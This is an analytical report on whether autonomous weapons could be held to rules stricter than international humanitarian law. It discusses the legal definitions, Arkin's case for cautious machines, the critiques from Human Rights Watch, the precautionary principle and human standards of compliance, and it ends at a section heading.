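# Conservative and precautionary rules for autonomous weapons

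## Autonomous weapons and the law that governs their use

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Someone has to launch it or switch it on, but nobody approves each attack. The Turkish news site Anews explained in a report on the November 2026 arms talks in Geneva that the person who activated the weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. Navies have used automatic guns of this kind against incoming missiles for decades. In the last few years, the war between Russia and Ukraine has brought cheap drones with some of the same abilities to the land battlefield, where civilians live, and whether anyone can use such weapons within the laws of war has become a practical question.

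One proposal is to hold autonomous weapons to stricter rules than the law does, so that they don't fire in cases where a soldier might. Whether this could work depends on the type of weapon and on what the law requires of the people who use it.

### What counts as autonomous

States discuss these weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted by consensus a characterisation of autonomous weapons. It covers any combination of weapons and technological components, operating together, that can identify, select and engage (attack) a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", with loss of life as the result.

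Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari, an international lawyer, argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that dropping those words may have widened the definition. A weather station that feeds data to a missile battery fell outside the old wording, because the battery can fire without the data. Under the new wording, the weapon may be a loose network in which a sensor finds a vehicle, a computer elsewhere confirms it, and a launcher in a third place fires. The parts may swap roles the next time. The group's chair maintained that the meaning had not changed. If Sari is right, anyone who wants to put rules "in the weapon" must first work out which component should hold them.

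The other widely used definition comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which applies across the US military. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the directive's categories depend mainly on the operator's role, not on the machine's sophistication. A weapon can therefore be autonomous without artificial intelligence, and many weapons that use it are not autonomous. Having a second program choose the target does not make a weapon any less autonomous, because an operator under the directive is a person, as Sari (2026) notes in a working paper on target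 selection. Much of the literature uses a shorthand in which a human is "in the loop" (chooses the target), "on the loop" (watches, and can stop the attack) or "out of the loop".

An armed drone is an uncrewed vehicle, usually an aircraft, that carries a weapon or is itself one. It may be remotely piloted, partly autonomous or autonomous. If a remote pilot watches a video feed, picks out a truck and fires, the drone is not an autonomous weapon, even if software keeps the aircraft level.

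The Pentagon classes a drone as semi-autonomous if the pilot marks a tank on the screen and the drone then tracks the tank and steers itself into it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target, provided that the operator decides which target, or which specific group of targets, to attack. "Fire and forget" missiles belong to the same class.

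A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area and then dives onto a target. If its operator draws a box on a map and loads the silhouette of one model of tank, and the munition attacks whatever it finds there that matches, it is autonomous. Under the directive, an operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank is only a class, and choosing a class does not count as choosing a target. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* takes the same position, keeping a weapon within its characterisation even when a human sets the parameters of its targets. Two drones with identical hardware can therefore be classified differently, depending on whether the operator selected particular tanks or only specified a model.

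A warship's automatic missile defence is autonomous too. Once the crew switches it on, radar and computer detect, classify and shoot at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could approve each shot. Because the crew can break off an engagement, the Pentagon calls the system "operator-supervised", and it exempts such systems from its special senior review when they defend crewed ships against objects in time-critical attacks. It is less clear whether the Geneva wording covers the system. Shooting down an incoming missile kills no one on board, but the same gun may be able to hit a crewed aircraft, and the Geneva characterisation depends on what a system can do. The December draft left room to exclude certain types of system later.

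Most of the argument about lawful use concerns weapons like the loitering munition. Less of it concerns ships' guns that fire at objects flying like missiles, because there are few civilians on the open sea.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict, and it applies to autonomous weapons as it does to rifles. States have not agreed on a treaty specific to autonomous weapons, but even governments that see no need for one accept that IHL applies. According to a machine transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate repeated in September 2026 that IHL applies in full to weapons that use AI.

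The relevant rules are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually cited as Additional Protocol I. By April 2010, 169 states had accepted it, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) edition, *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. That matters less because rules on the conduct of hostilities also exist as customary law, which according to the ICRC's casebook covers civil wars as well as wars between states.

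**Distinction** is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants, at civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and at military objects (Articles 48, 51 and 52). For example, a sniper may shoot an enemy soldier crossing a market square but not the stallholder beside him.

The example is easy because the soldier wears a uniform. Under Article 51, a civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 52, an ordinary house becomes a lawful target when its use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at that moment. Article 41 protects soldiers who surrender or whose wounds put them out of the fight. Software can learn to recognize a tank by its shape, but surrender and direct participation depend on what a person is doing, and the same man with the same rifle may look the same on camera whether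 he is surrendering or fighting.

**Proportionality** bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage (Article 51(5)(b), repeated in Article 57). For example, an officer may not bring down an apartment block full of people to destroy one parked fuel truck.

The Protocol requires an attacker to compare expected civilian harm with expected military advantage, but it gives no formula for weighing one against the other. Both are forecasts, because the test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, not on how many people died. The advantage must also be "concrete and direct", so it depends on the commander's plan. For example, destroying a bridge may offer a large advantage before the enemy crosses it but none afterward.

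**Precautions in attack** are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify targets and to avoid or reduce civilian harm (Article 57). For example, a battery commander with a reconnaissance drone would use it to check again whether a column on the road is a convoy of refugees before firing.

Article 57 also obliges attackers to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, to warn the population where circumstances permit, and to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The wording is deliberately loose. Queguiner, in an article for the International Review of the Red Cross, argues that it still sets clear standards of conduct while allowing for the mistakes and misjudgements that are inevitable in war. According to the CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a guide from a NATO-affiliated research centre, the law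 demands more care as the danger to civilians rises. A separate rule covers doubt about whether a person or object is civilian, and it is directly relevant to how certain a target's identification must be before an autonomous weapon fires.

The duty to call off an attack when it "becomes apparent" that it would be unlawful is particularly hard to apply to autonomous weapons. A pilot who sees children run into the street can pull away. If a munition has been out of contact for half an hour, nobody at base can see such a change, and only the sensors and software its makers built into it can stop the attack.

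### Who has to obey, and which orders come on top

Strictly speaking, a weapon cannot comply with the law, because it has no legal obligations. The December 2025 Geneva draft places these obligations "on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines", and adds that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Article 57 of the Protocol likewise addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The experts' final report of September 2026 reflects the same idea by affirming that compliance requires human control and judgment, as summarized in Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

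A commander uses a rule in a weapon's software to meet the commander's own legal duty, much like the fuse setting on a shell. If the rule allows an attack on a school bus, investigators will ask what the people who wrote it, approved it and relied on it knew. An infantryman can decide who is a combatant at the moment of firing, but whoever launches a munition that searches for targets has to decide beforehand, for every person and vehicle it might meet. "A lawful weapon" is still a useful phrase, as long as it means a weapon whose attacks would be lawful if a person had carried them out with the same information.

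Soldiers must also follow rules of engagement, which are their military's own orders on when and how they may use force. These rules must stay within the law and are often stricter than it. For instance, the law may allow a patrol to fire on an enemy truck just short of a neutral country's border, while the patrol's orders forbid it because the government does not want shells landing on the other side. The reasons for stricter rules are often political, such as keeping an ally's support, avoiding escalation, or keeping the goodwill of a population.

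The Pentagon's directive requires everyone who authorises or operates an autonomous weapon to follow the rules of engagement, as well as the law of war, treaties and weapon safety rules. Its definition of an "unintended engagement" also includes collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Armies already write rules of engagement that are tighter than the law and train people to keep to them. This practice is difficult to extend to autonomous weapons because such orders rely on the reader's judgement. A sergeant can interpret "Do not fire near the border unless the patrol is in danger", but a munition needs a distance in metres and some measurable sign of danger.

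### What armed drones do now

The best-documented autonomy in use is guidance over the last stretch of a weapon's flight. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), by a specialist in weapons technology, describes a Ukrainian attack in November 2025 in which a drone flown by video link lost contact with its operator and then hit what was probably a Russian tank. The operator had chosen the target, so the weapon was semi-autonomous. Much of the appeal of this guidance comes from jamming, because a drone that can complete an attack without its operator is more useful when the enemy can cut the link.

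In July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Salon, human operators picked the station as the target area, and onboard software chose the final aim point. Humans made the decision that mattered most in law, to attack a petrol station at all, and no rule about aim points would have applied to it. People will nonetheless cite the strike as a case of autonomous killing.

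The strongest candidate for a fully autonomous drone in combat is the Russian V2U, reportedly in the field since early 2025. Ukrainian analysts who took apart recovered drones found a small Nvidia computer for running AI software, and variants recovered in late 2025 no longer had external communications equipment. Salon concludes that the drone can choose and attack targets on its own after launch. The missing equipment is good evidence that nobody could approve an attack in flight. It is weaker evidence that the drone selects its own targets, since a cruise missile with fixed coordinates also needs no link. Settling that question would require the list of targets or target types that the crew loaded before launch. The analysts also work for one side in the war. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation of Russia's long-range weapons,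 has the same limitation, because it relays Ukrainian intelligence reports of Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose their own targets.

Statements that "the operator is still needed" also require careful reading. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, an expert thinks it is too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons and warns that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could malfunction and endanger friendly troops or civilians. He then describes an operator guiding a drone to an area, where it searches for and identifies the target by itself. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the drone is semi-autonomous if the operator had a particular target in mind, but autonomous if the operator supplied only a type of target. An army could truthfully report in either case that a human was involved.

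Salon finds no dependable estimate of how many drones with such functions the two armies are using, and judges them a small share of the millions both sides have deployed. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that lethal autonomous weapons were not yet in widespread development, and that senior US officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing any. By September, Human Rights Watch cited growing reports of autonomous weapons already on the battlefield. These accounts are compatible if a few systems came into use before the rest. However, video of a strike does not show what part a person played in it, and Anews cautions that public information often fails to establish this.

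The record of actual attacks cannot yet show how lawfully autonomous weapons behave, so the case for trusting them rests largely on their design and on tests. The Pentagon's directive requires unintended engagements to be kept to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" and expressly does not require the lowest possible risk. A weapon that never fired would never hit a civilian, but it would fail that requirement because it could not meet mission objectives. The question is whether written rules can make a weapon that does fire at least as lawful as the people it replaces.

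## Conservative rules and the case for holding machines to them

A conservative rule forbids all unlawful attacks, and also some lawful ones in order to prevent wrongful attacks. For example, an army might program a munition to obey every legal prohibition and also never to attack a tank within 500 metres of a house.

A rule that is stricter than the law in one respect but laxer in another is not conservative in this sense. One example is a rule that has a munition avoid houses but lets it attack a tank crew climbing out with their hands up.

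Giving up lawful attacks can protect civilians because the law judges attackers by what they could reasonably know. An officer may check a column of vehicles by every means available, reasonably conclude that it is an enemy supply convoy, and attack it, killing families fleeing a town. He may have broken no law, even though the families were not lawful targets. Such an attack is a wrongful engagement, meaning an attack on friendly forces or on a person or object that nobody may lawfully attack, whether or not anyone is to blame. Conservative rules are meant to prevent such attacks, along with mistakes caused by the weapon's own sensors. They also cause missed engagements, which are lawful and wanted attacks that the weapon does not carry out.

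A strict rule protects people only if it forbids the attacks that would have been mistakes. Suppose a munition will meet 100 vehicles that its software classifies as tanks, of which 95 are tanks and five are tractors. The 500-metre rule stops it from attacking four of the tractors, but also 30 of the tanks. If all five tractors had been out in the fields, the rule would still have stopped the attacks on the 30 tanks, but it would have protected nobody.

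Like conservative rules, precautions in attack make an attacker slower to fire, but the law already requires them. A commander who sends his reconnaissance drone for a second look is only complying with the law. A conservative rule would forbid him to fire even after he has taken all feasible precautions and the law would allow the attack.

The phrase "precautionary principle" can be confusing because it has two meanings. Breeze (2023), in written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, uses it for a principle of IHL, the duty to take precautions, which applies to an officer planning an attack. In environmental law, and in most of the debate about banning autonomous weapons, it means that serious possible harm can justify restricting a technology before anyone has proved the harm. From here on, this report uses the phrase in the environmental sense, which applies to governments deciding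 whether to allow a kind of weapon at all.

A conservative rule keeps an autonomous weapon in service but shortens the list of things it may do. A ban on autonomous weapons is not the strictest form of such a rule, because it forbids the weapon but leaves the same attacks lawful by other means. An army could still destroy the same tank with a missile if a human operator picked out the target. *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, proposed a ban that would not have covered remotely controlled drones.

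### Rules, standards and deliberate over-inclusion

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "drive no faster than 50 kilometres an hour", from standards, such as "drive with reasonable care". Whoever writes a rule does most of the judging in advance, while a standard leaves it to the person who applies it. Proportionality is a standard. According to Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), the accepted test is whether a "reasonable military commander" would have launched the attack. The organisation doubts that a machine could meet this test, because what is reasonable depends on the situation and partly on ethical judgement.

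Rules sometimes produce bad results, a problem the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer analysed in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). Measured against its purpose, a speed limit is over-inclusive because it forbids a careful driver to speed on an empty road at dawn, and under-inclusive because it lets a drunk drive at 45. Anyone who follows a rule accepts some results like these. If people set the rule aside each time it produced a bad result, it would no longer work as a rule.

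Conservative rules are deliberately over-inclusive. For example, proportionality would be hard for a munition to assess, so a programmer can instead forbid any attack when there is a sign of a civilian within the blast radius. If there really are no civilians or civilian property there, the expected civilian harm is zero and the attack cannot be disproportionate. This test is easier to apply, but it also rules out every attack that would have caused some civilian harm but not an excessive amount.

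*Killer Robots*, an article in the American magazine *Reason*, summarizes the design as "When in doubt, don't attack." This is still a standard rather than a rule, because it does not say how much doubt is too much, and an engineer would have to set a numerical threshold. The design is also still under-inclusive, though unintentionally. The test for civilians in the blast radius will not protect a family hiding in a cellar where the camera cannot see them.

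Park's *Ronald C. Arkin*, a summary of the roboticist's 2009 book for the legal website Just Security, includes comments by two international lawyers. Philip Alston thinks reducing the laws of war to programmable formulae is far more problematic than Arkin suggests, and Sarah Knuckey points to a decade of heated argument about what "direct participation in hostilities" means. Both objections are strong against a machine that has to apply the whole law, but weaker against one held to conservative rules, which only has to recognise safe cases such as tanks on open ground with nobody nearby. Somebody still has to decide which cases are safe, and that person needs to understand the law and the sensors equally well.

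Opponents of the weapons also appeal to the clarity of rules. Human Rights Watch and IHRC argue that a ban is easier to enforce than regulation because nobody has to determine whether each use complied. A limit of 500 metres is clear to the programmer, but a foreign government examining a drone's wreckage may be unable to tell what limit was loaded.

### Arkin's argument

The fullest case for holding machines to stricter rules comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech whose research the US Department of Defense helped fund. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin expects robots to behave better than soldiers in war, though not perfectly.

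He argues that a robot need not protect itself, so when it is unsure of a target, it can wait where a soldier might feel forced to shoot. It has no fear or anger to distort its judgement, and it may carry better sensors than a soldier and combine more information in the time available. Engineers can also enforce its constraints with software that blocks forbidden attacks. Surveys of troops suggest that soldiers break the laws of war often enough to leave room for improvement. He concludes that a robot could comply better than soldiers do, and that even an imperfect one would save civilian lives.

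Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, reports that proponents still argue that autonomous weapons could outperform those that people operate and do less collateral harm. But Arkin's version of this claim was a forecast about machines that did not yet exist. He called his first steps very preliminary and listed "daunting problems" still to solve, including how to turn treaties into something a computer can reason with and how to tell combatants from civilians, which is nearly the whole difficulty.

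### Waiting for certainty

Arkin puts the ability to "act conservatively" first on his list. When a car speeds towards a checkpoint at night, the soldier on guard has to decide whether to shoot on poor information, because if it carries a bomb, he has only a few seconds before it is close enough to kill him. A robot in his place can let the car approach, which spares a driver who merely missed the sign and loses the army a machine if there is a bomb. In IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robotic Weapons Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, Arkin calls this a "first-do-no-harm" strategy. In Communications of the ACM, he adds that such machines could use quite different tactics, taking far more risk than soldiers can in order to find out whether someone is hostile.

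The checkpoint example depends on nobody standing next to the robot. But Arkin himself planned for robots to be embedded with troops, and his notes for The World, a US public radio programme, describe them doing specialised tasks such as countering snipers and clearing buildings. If a robot enters a room ahead of a squad and waits to be sure about the man behind the sofa, the delay may endanger the soldiers and the civilians they came to protect.

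Waiting also takes endurance. A ground robot can stand at a checkpoint all night, but a one-way attack drone with ten minutes of battery left cannot watch a farmhouse until morning. When the battery runs low, the drone has to attack on the information it has or crash without attacking. A conservative rule can make it crash, but that differs from the case Arkin describes, in which waiting leads to a better-informed decision. Self-sacrifice also does little to set this drone apart, because it destroys itself in every attack.

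A further problem is that the advantage comes from distance, not autonomy. A pilot flying an armed drone from another continent is also out of danger and can let the car approach. Human Rights Watch similarly says that semi-autonomous weapons already reduce military casualties while a person keeps the decision to fire. Arkin mentions documented abuses involving remotely piloted Predator and Reaper drones, so keeping the operator safe evidently does not prevent bad decisions. His first premise therefore favours robots over infantry, but not over remotely piloted drones. To improve on those drones, an autonomous weapon would need better judgement or sensing, or the ability to work when the enemy jams the radio link.

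### Fear, anger and mercy

Arkin's list of reasons why troops commit war crimes includes revenge for heavy losses, frustration and pleasure in killing, none of which motivate software. He also discusses "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information into what they already expect. He believes this helped cause the USS Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and writes that robots "need not be vulnerable" to it.

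Machines need not make the Vincennes mistake, but that is a design goal. If programmers start from a strong assumption that vehicles on a certain road are hostile, and the software gives too little weight to later evidence, the weapon can make the same mistake even though stress plays no part. It may repeat the mistake every time, since every copy runs the same software.

Human Rights Watch concedes that the point about fear and anger has some merit, but objects that a machine that lacks anger also lacks mercy. People are generally reluctant to kill, and the organisation cites a retired US Army Ranger's research finding that many soldiers would die before overcoming that reluctance. This matters most when orders are criminal. Even hardened troops may turn on a leader who tells them to fire on their own people, but a leader with autonomous weapons would not have to fear this. The International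 Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigned with Peter Asaro, Robert Sparrow and Noel Sharkey, wanted international law to ban the weapons altogether.

Some of this mercy goes beyond what the law requires. A soldier who decides not to shoot an enemy army cook carrying water has spared a lawful target, in effect applying a conservative rule he made up on the spot. Programmers can copy part of that behaviour, for example by forbidding attacks on anyone who is not visibly carrying a weapon, but only for situations they have thought of. Such a rule restrains a murderous government only if the government cannot rewrite it.

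Nobody has measured whether human mercy outweighs human cruelty. Human Rights Watch infers that soldiers must be even more reluctant to kill civilians than to kill enemies, which it presents as a reasonable assumption rather than a finding. Arkin treats soldiers' reluctance to kill as a weakness. He cites a Second World War study in which only 15 per cent of the soldiers interviewed had fired at enemy positions, and takes this to show a lack of "offensive spirit", though historians have since disputed the study's figures. It is awkward to recommend robots both because they will hold fire more often than soldiers and because soldiers hold fire too much, but the case for conservative rules needs only the first claim.

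### Better sensors and binding constraints

The sensors Arkin had in mind include radar that sees through walls, acoustic and seismic detectors, and feeds from other machines and from human intelligence. A cheap attack drone carries little of this equipment. Even with all of it, a weapon would have to interpret what it detects. Human Rights Watch argues that telling a fighter from a civilian, or from a soldier who is surrendering, often requires reading intentions from tone of voice, facial expression or posture.

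*International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, by Marchant, Allenby, Arkin and colleagues, describes a surrender to an unarmed drone during the 1991 Gulf War. Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island raised makeshift white flags to a Pioneer drone that was assessing damage from a battleship's shelling, and so avoided another bombardment. The people who received the drone's pictures could understand what the flags meant. An autonomous weapon over the same island would have needed either a way to recognise improvised flags or a conservative rule broad enough to spare anyone standing still in the open. The rule would be much easier to build, but it would also spare many soldiers who had no intention of surrendering.

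Some lawyers reject the premise that the weapon itself has to pass a test of perception. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Texas National Security Review, 2025) contends that critics misunderstand the principle of distinction, define autonomous weapons too broadly and ignore how armies are developing and deploying them. Since distinction is a duty on people, a commander could satisfy it with a fairly unsophisticated weapon by choosing where to use it. That is a fair reading of the law, but it makes the lawfulness of the attack depend much more on where and when the commander uses the weapon than on any superior judgement in the machine.

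Arkin's claim about binding constraints has a similar gap. In Park's summary, Arkin's robot maps what its sensors detect onto possible actions, and constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement remove the forbidden ones. An "ethical governor" reviews each proposed action before the robot carries it out. Unlike a soldier, the robot cannot ignore an order not to fire on ambulances. But if its software mistakes an ambulance for a missile launcher, the rule is not triggered, and the robot can kill the crew even though the constraint is working as designed. Park notes that Arkin's explanation of the programming assumes, hypothetically, that all the other necessary technologies already exist, and reliable recognition is one of them.

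In *Autonomy and uncertainty*, Bhuta and Pantazopoulos (2016) criticise starting from a definition of an autonomous weapon as one that finds and attacks targets in compliance with IHL. They argue that this turns nearly every legal question into an engineering question, which a lawyer can only answer with "If what the programmers and engineers claim is true, then…". The definition also skips the earlier questions of how an army should design, test and authorise such a weapon. Lawyers assessing a conservative rule face the same problem, because "It attacks only tanks" describes only what the programmer intended until somebody has tested it.

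### Who decides how cautious the weapon is

Arkin's robots are cautious because people have made them so. He writes that a commanding officer can use them in a self-sacrificing manner "if needed and appropriate", so the officer can also decide against it. A robot that costs several million dollars may get more protection than Arkin assumes. *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons* (Fleming, 2025), a Nature interview with the international lawyer Nehal Bhuta, raises the worse possibility that a weapon might calculate that large numbers of civilian deaths are acceptable in order to kill one suspected enemy soldier. It would do so because of the weights people had given it.

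An army that is losing ground will be tempted to loosen such settings, perhaps cutting the 500 metres to 200, and one update can change a whole fleet overnight. Soldiers bend their rules too. In the survey Arkin relies on, just under a tenth of troops said their unit modified its rules of engagement to accomplish the mission. But an army has to persuade or order each soldier to behave differently, and some will object.

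Human Rights Watch expects this kind of drift. It reports that defenders of autonomous weapons point to uses that would put few civilians at risk, such as attacks on isolated targets in deserts, robotic submarines and the interception of rockets. Such uses date back to at least 1943, when, according to Fleming, the United States first used the Mark 24 "Fido" torpedo, which homed in on submarines by sound. Human Rights Watch replies that proponents of cluster munitions also talked about lone military targets in empty deserts, but armies went on to use the munitions in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. The comparison is a serious warning against relying on promises about how a weapon will be used. It is a weaker argument against limits that an officer in the field cannot change, although someone more senior will usually be able to change them.

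Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the loop*, give the best-known legal defence of autonomous weapons. They argue that the weapons are not unlawful as such and that the lawfulness of an attack depends on how and where people use them. Schmitt opened a separate reply to Human Rights Watch with "A sword is never a killer, it is a tool in the killer's hands." On this view, commanders are responsible because they choose the settings, so their power to choose is no objection to the weapons. An officer who sends a loosely set munition into a crowded town is at fault. Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, also wanted a human override, and warned in a 2012 article that it would achieve little if the operator simply approved each attack without scrutiny.

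One objection is that an officer may be unable to foresee what the weapon will do. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors answer for crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Human Rights Watch argues that this doctrine is poorly suited to machines, because a machine cannot form a criminal intention and its behaviour may surprise the commander. Conservative rules help because a munition limited to fewer kinds of target and place is easier to predict, which makes it harder for the officer who launched it to claim surprise.

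Arkin answers his critics by making his support conditional. He expected robots to replace soldiers only in narrow roles and did not want them used where there are high concentrations of civilians. In *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, he accepts a moratorium until the weapons are shown to be safe and effective, and says that governments should ban them if the technology cannot reduce collateral damage. The philosopher Lucas (2013), in *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*, asks for less than Arkin does. He thinks that talk of "ethical" machines only confuses matters, and that armies need machines that are safe, reliable and lawful, and that demonstrably match or exceed people doing similar tasks. Lucas's version withstands most of the objections above because it requires a demonstration that the machine meets this standard rather than assuming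 that it will.

### The precautionary principle

Arkin would write caution into the weapon's rules, but critics apply it to the decision to have such weapons and reach the opposite result. Human Rights Watch and IHRC rely on Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 UN environment conference. Under this principle, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Human Rights Watch and IHRC argue that autonomous weapons fit every element: the harm to civilians would be serious, the technology would be hard to remove once armies had it, it is unknown whether better engineering would solve the problems, and a treaty would be cost-effective given the harm it might prevent.

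Much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Defenders of the weapons say that nobody has shown a technical solution to be impossible. Human Rights Watch and IHRC answer that nobody has shown one will work, and that under the precautionary principle, as they describe it, whoever wants to do the risky thing must show that it is safe. They call this a general principle of international law, but its legal status is disputed even for the environment, and extending it to weapons is an argument by analogy. They also worry that, because engineers improve such systems through trial and error, civilians would suffer from the errors in war.

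Precaution can also be a reason not to ban autonomous weapons. If conservative rules would make these weapons safer than soldiers, a ban would also lead to civilian deaths, and nobody can prove that harm in advance either. Arkin argues in Communications of the ACM that Human Rights Watch has treated precision-guided munitions as a moral imperative in cities, and that a smarter weapon that can decide when not to fire may deserve the same treatment. The analogy holds only if the weapon finds the right target more reliably, which is disputed.

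Arkin and his opponents agree on keeping the weapons out of use for now. Arkin would lift his moratorium once somebody has shown them to be safe and effective, whereas Human Rights Watch and IHRC want a treaty that permanently bans their use. Arkin says more research is needed to find out whether the weapons can reduce civilian harm. Human Rights Watch and IHRC would forbid development aimed specifically at fully autonomous weapons, on the grounds that governments rarely give up what they have paid for. In 2013, they could still write that such weapons did not exist. The Russian V2U has reportedly been in the field since early 2025, so it is probably too late for a preemptive ban.

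States can take precautions without banning autonomous weapons. Bhuta and Pantazopoulos take principles for handling uncertainty from international environmental law and argue that states could consider them in reviews under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires a state to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. This would apply precaution during design and testing, before the weapon is fielded. In his 2025 interview with Fleming, Bhuta said that a ban would be ineffective because some states would refuse it and the technology would soon outgrow it. He wants a cautious approach to development and use under common international rules. A government could follow that advice and also require conservative rules, in which case the review would have to establish whether the rules work in the weapon as built.

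### The dignity objection

Some people would object even to a weapon that never broke the law. They think a machine should not decide to kill a human being, because it cannot understand what a life is worth or what it means to end one. Human Rights Watch connects this view with the principle of human dignity in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should not have power over life and death. He thought no level of technical competence could override this objection.

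Stricter rules do not answer this objection. They can reduce the number of people a weapon kills and make it more likely that those people are lawful targets, but the objection applies in full even to the clearest lawful target, an armed enemy soldier alone in a field. If the rules keep the weapon from firing on 99 people and it kills the hundredth because he matches a pattern, nobody has considered whether that man should die, however close a match the rules require.

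The obvious reply is that war has never offered soldiers much consideration. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates does not think about the individuals under the shells. Lucas argues that a lawful mission does not become unlawful merely because the technology changes, unless the new means are evil in themselves, and he notes that the ethicist Wendell Wallach has proposed placing autonomous weapons in that class, alongside biological weapons. If Schmitt is right that the weapon is only a tool, then the commander who launched it did decide to kill, and the remaining objection is that he did not know whom he would kill. The artillery crew does not know either, so anyone who holds the objection has to explain why it is worse for a machine to select a particular victim than for a shell to kill whoever is there.

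One possible explanation is that an autonomous weapon compares individuals and picks some of them to die, whereas a shell treats everyone under it alike. How troubling that is depends partly on what "autonomous" means. *Robots and Respect* sets out a range from a weapon that can do something significant without direct oversight to a moral agent with free will. A moral agent might be capable of respecting its victim, while a machine at the other end arguably makes no decision. The weapons that armies are building fall between these extremes, because they can choose whom to kill but cannot understand the choice.

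The feeling behind the objection is widespread. Human Rights Watch cites a 2015 survey of 1,002 people in 54 countries in which 56 per cent opposed developing and using the weapons. The most common main reason, given by 34 per cent of all respondents, was that humans should always make life-and-death decisions. The sample is too small to show much about any one country, and opinion may have changed since. Bhuta and Pantazopoulos expect states, ethicists and lawyers to go on disagreeing reasonably about dignity, which seems right, since no test of a weapon could settle the matter. The only stricter rule that would satisfy the objection is one that limits the weapons to attacking incoming missiles, radars or empty vehicles, which amounts to a ban on using them to kill people.

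## The human standard of compliance

Lucas wants machines that demonstrably match or exceed people at similar tasks, and Arkin wants robots that outperform soldiers. To test a weapon against either demand, an army has to know how well people perform and decide which people to compare it with. "As good as a human" can mean as good as the law's reasonable commander, soldiers as they behave on average, or the best-trained force under good conditions.

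### Three standards under one name

The legal standard applies to each attack separately, so an error rate alone cannot show whether a force complied. A force can make many honest mistakes and stay within the law. An officer who knowingly bombs a working school commits a war crime, even if all his other attacks were lawful.

Average human compliance includes the conduct of soldiers who are exhausted, frightened or badly led, so it can fall below what the law requires. If a few soldiers in every battalion shot prisoners, a weapon that shot prisoners as often would match the average, but anyone who knowingly deployed it would be committing a crime.

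The hardest human standard for an autonomous weapon to meet is set by the best-trained soldiers when they have clear images, have time to study them, and are not under fire. Few soldiers work in these conditions for long, but armies know how to create them for some attacks, especially those planned in advance.

In a 2018 report for CNA, a research organisation that analyses US military operations, Larry Lewis describes a case that distinguishes between the standards. On 15 May 2011, American soldiers at an observation post in Kunar, a mountainous Afghan province, watched a group on the next ridge digging and moving rocks. The enemy had attacked the soldiers every day of the previous week. One figure seemed to have a weapon slung over its back, and nobody in the group wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them all for men. Their commander approved an attack in self-defence, which killed one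 girl and wounded four. The girls, aged 6 to 17, had been using sickles to cut grass for their animals, and had taken off their scarves to carry it.

If an autonomous weapon at that post had received the same pictures and fired, the officer who relied on it might well have met the legal standard. Lewis treats the real attack as a human error of a kind that IHL does not class as a war crime. That is not quite a finding that the attack was lawful, but a lawyer could argue that a reasonable commander would have done the same. The weapon would fail if it were held to the standard of the best-trained force. Two years earlier, the coalition in Afghanistan had begun to put more weight on "pattern of life", a record of what civilians in a place normally do, and a force with such a record for this ridge might have known who cut grass there. The weapon can't be compared with the average, because nobody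 knows at how many other posts troops watched villagers with sickles and held their fire.

### Whether matching people is enough

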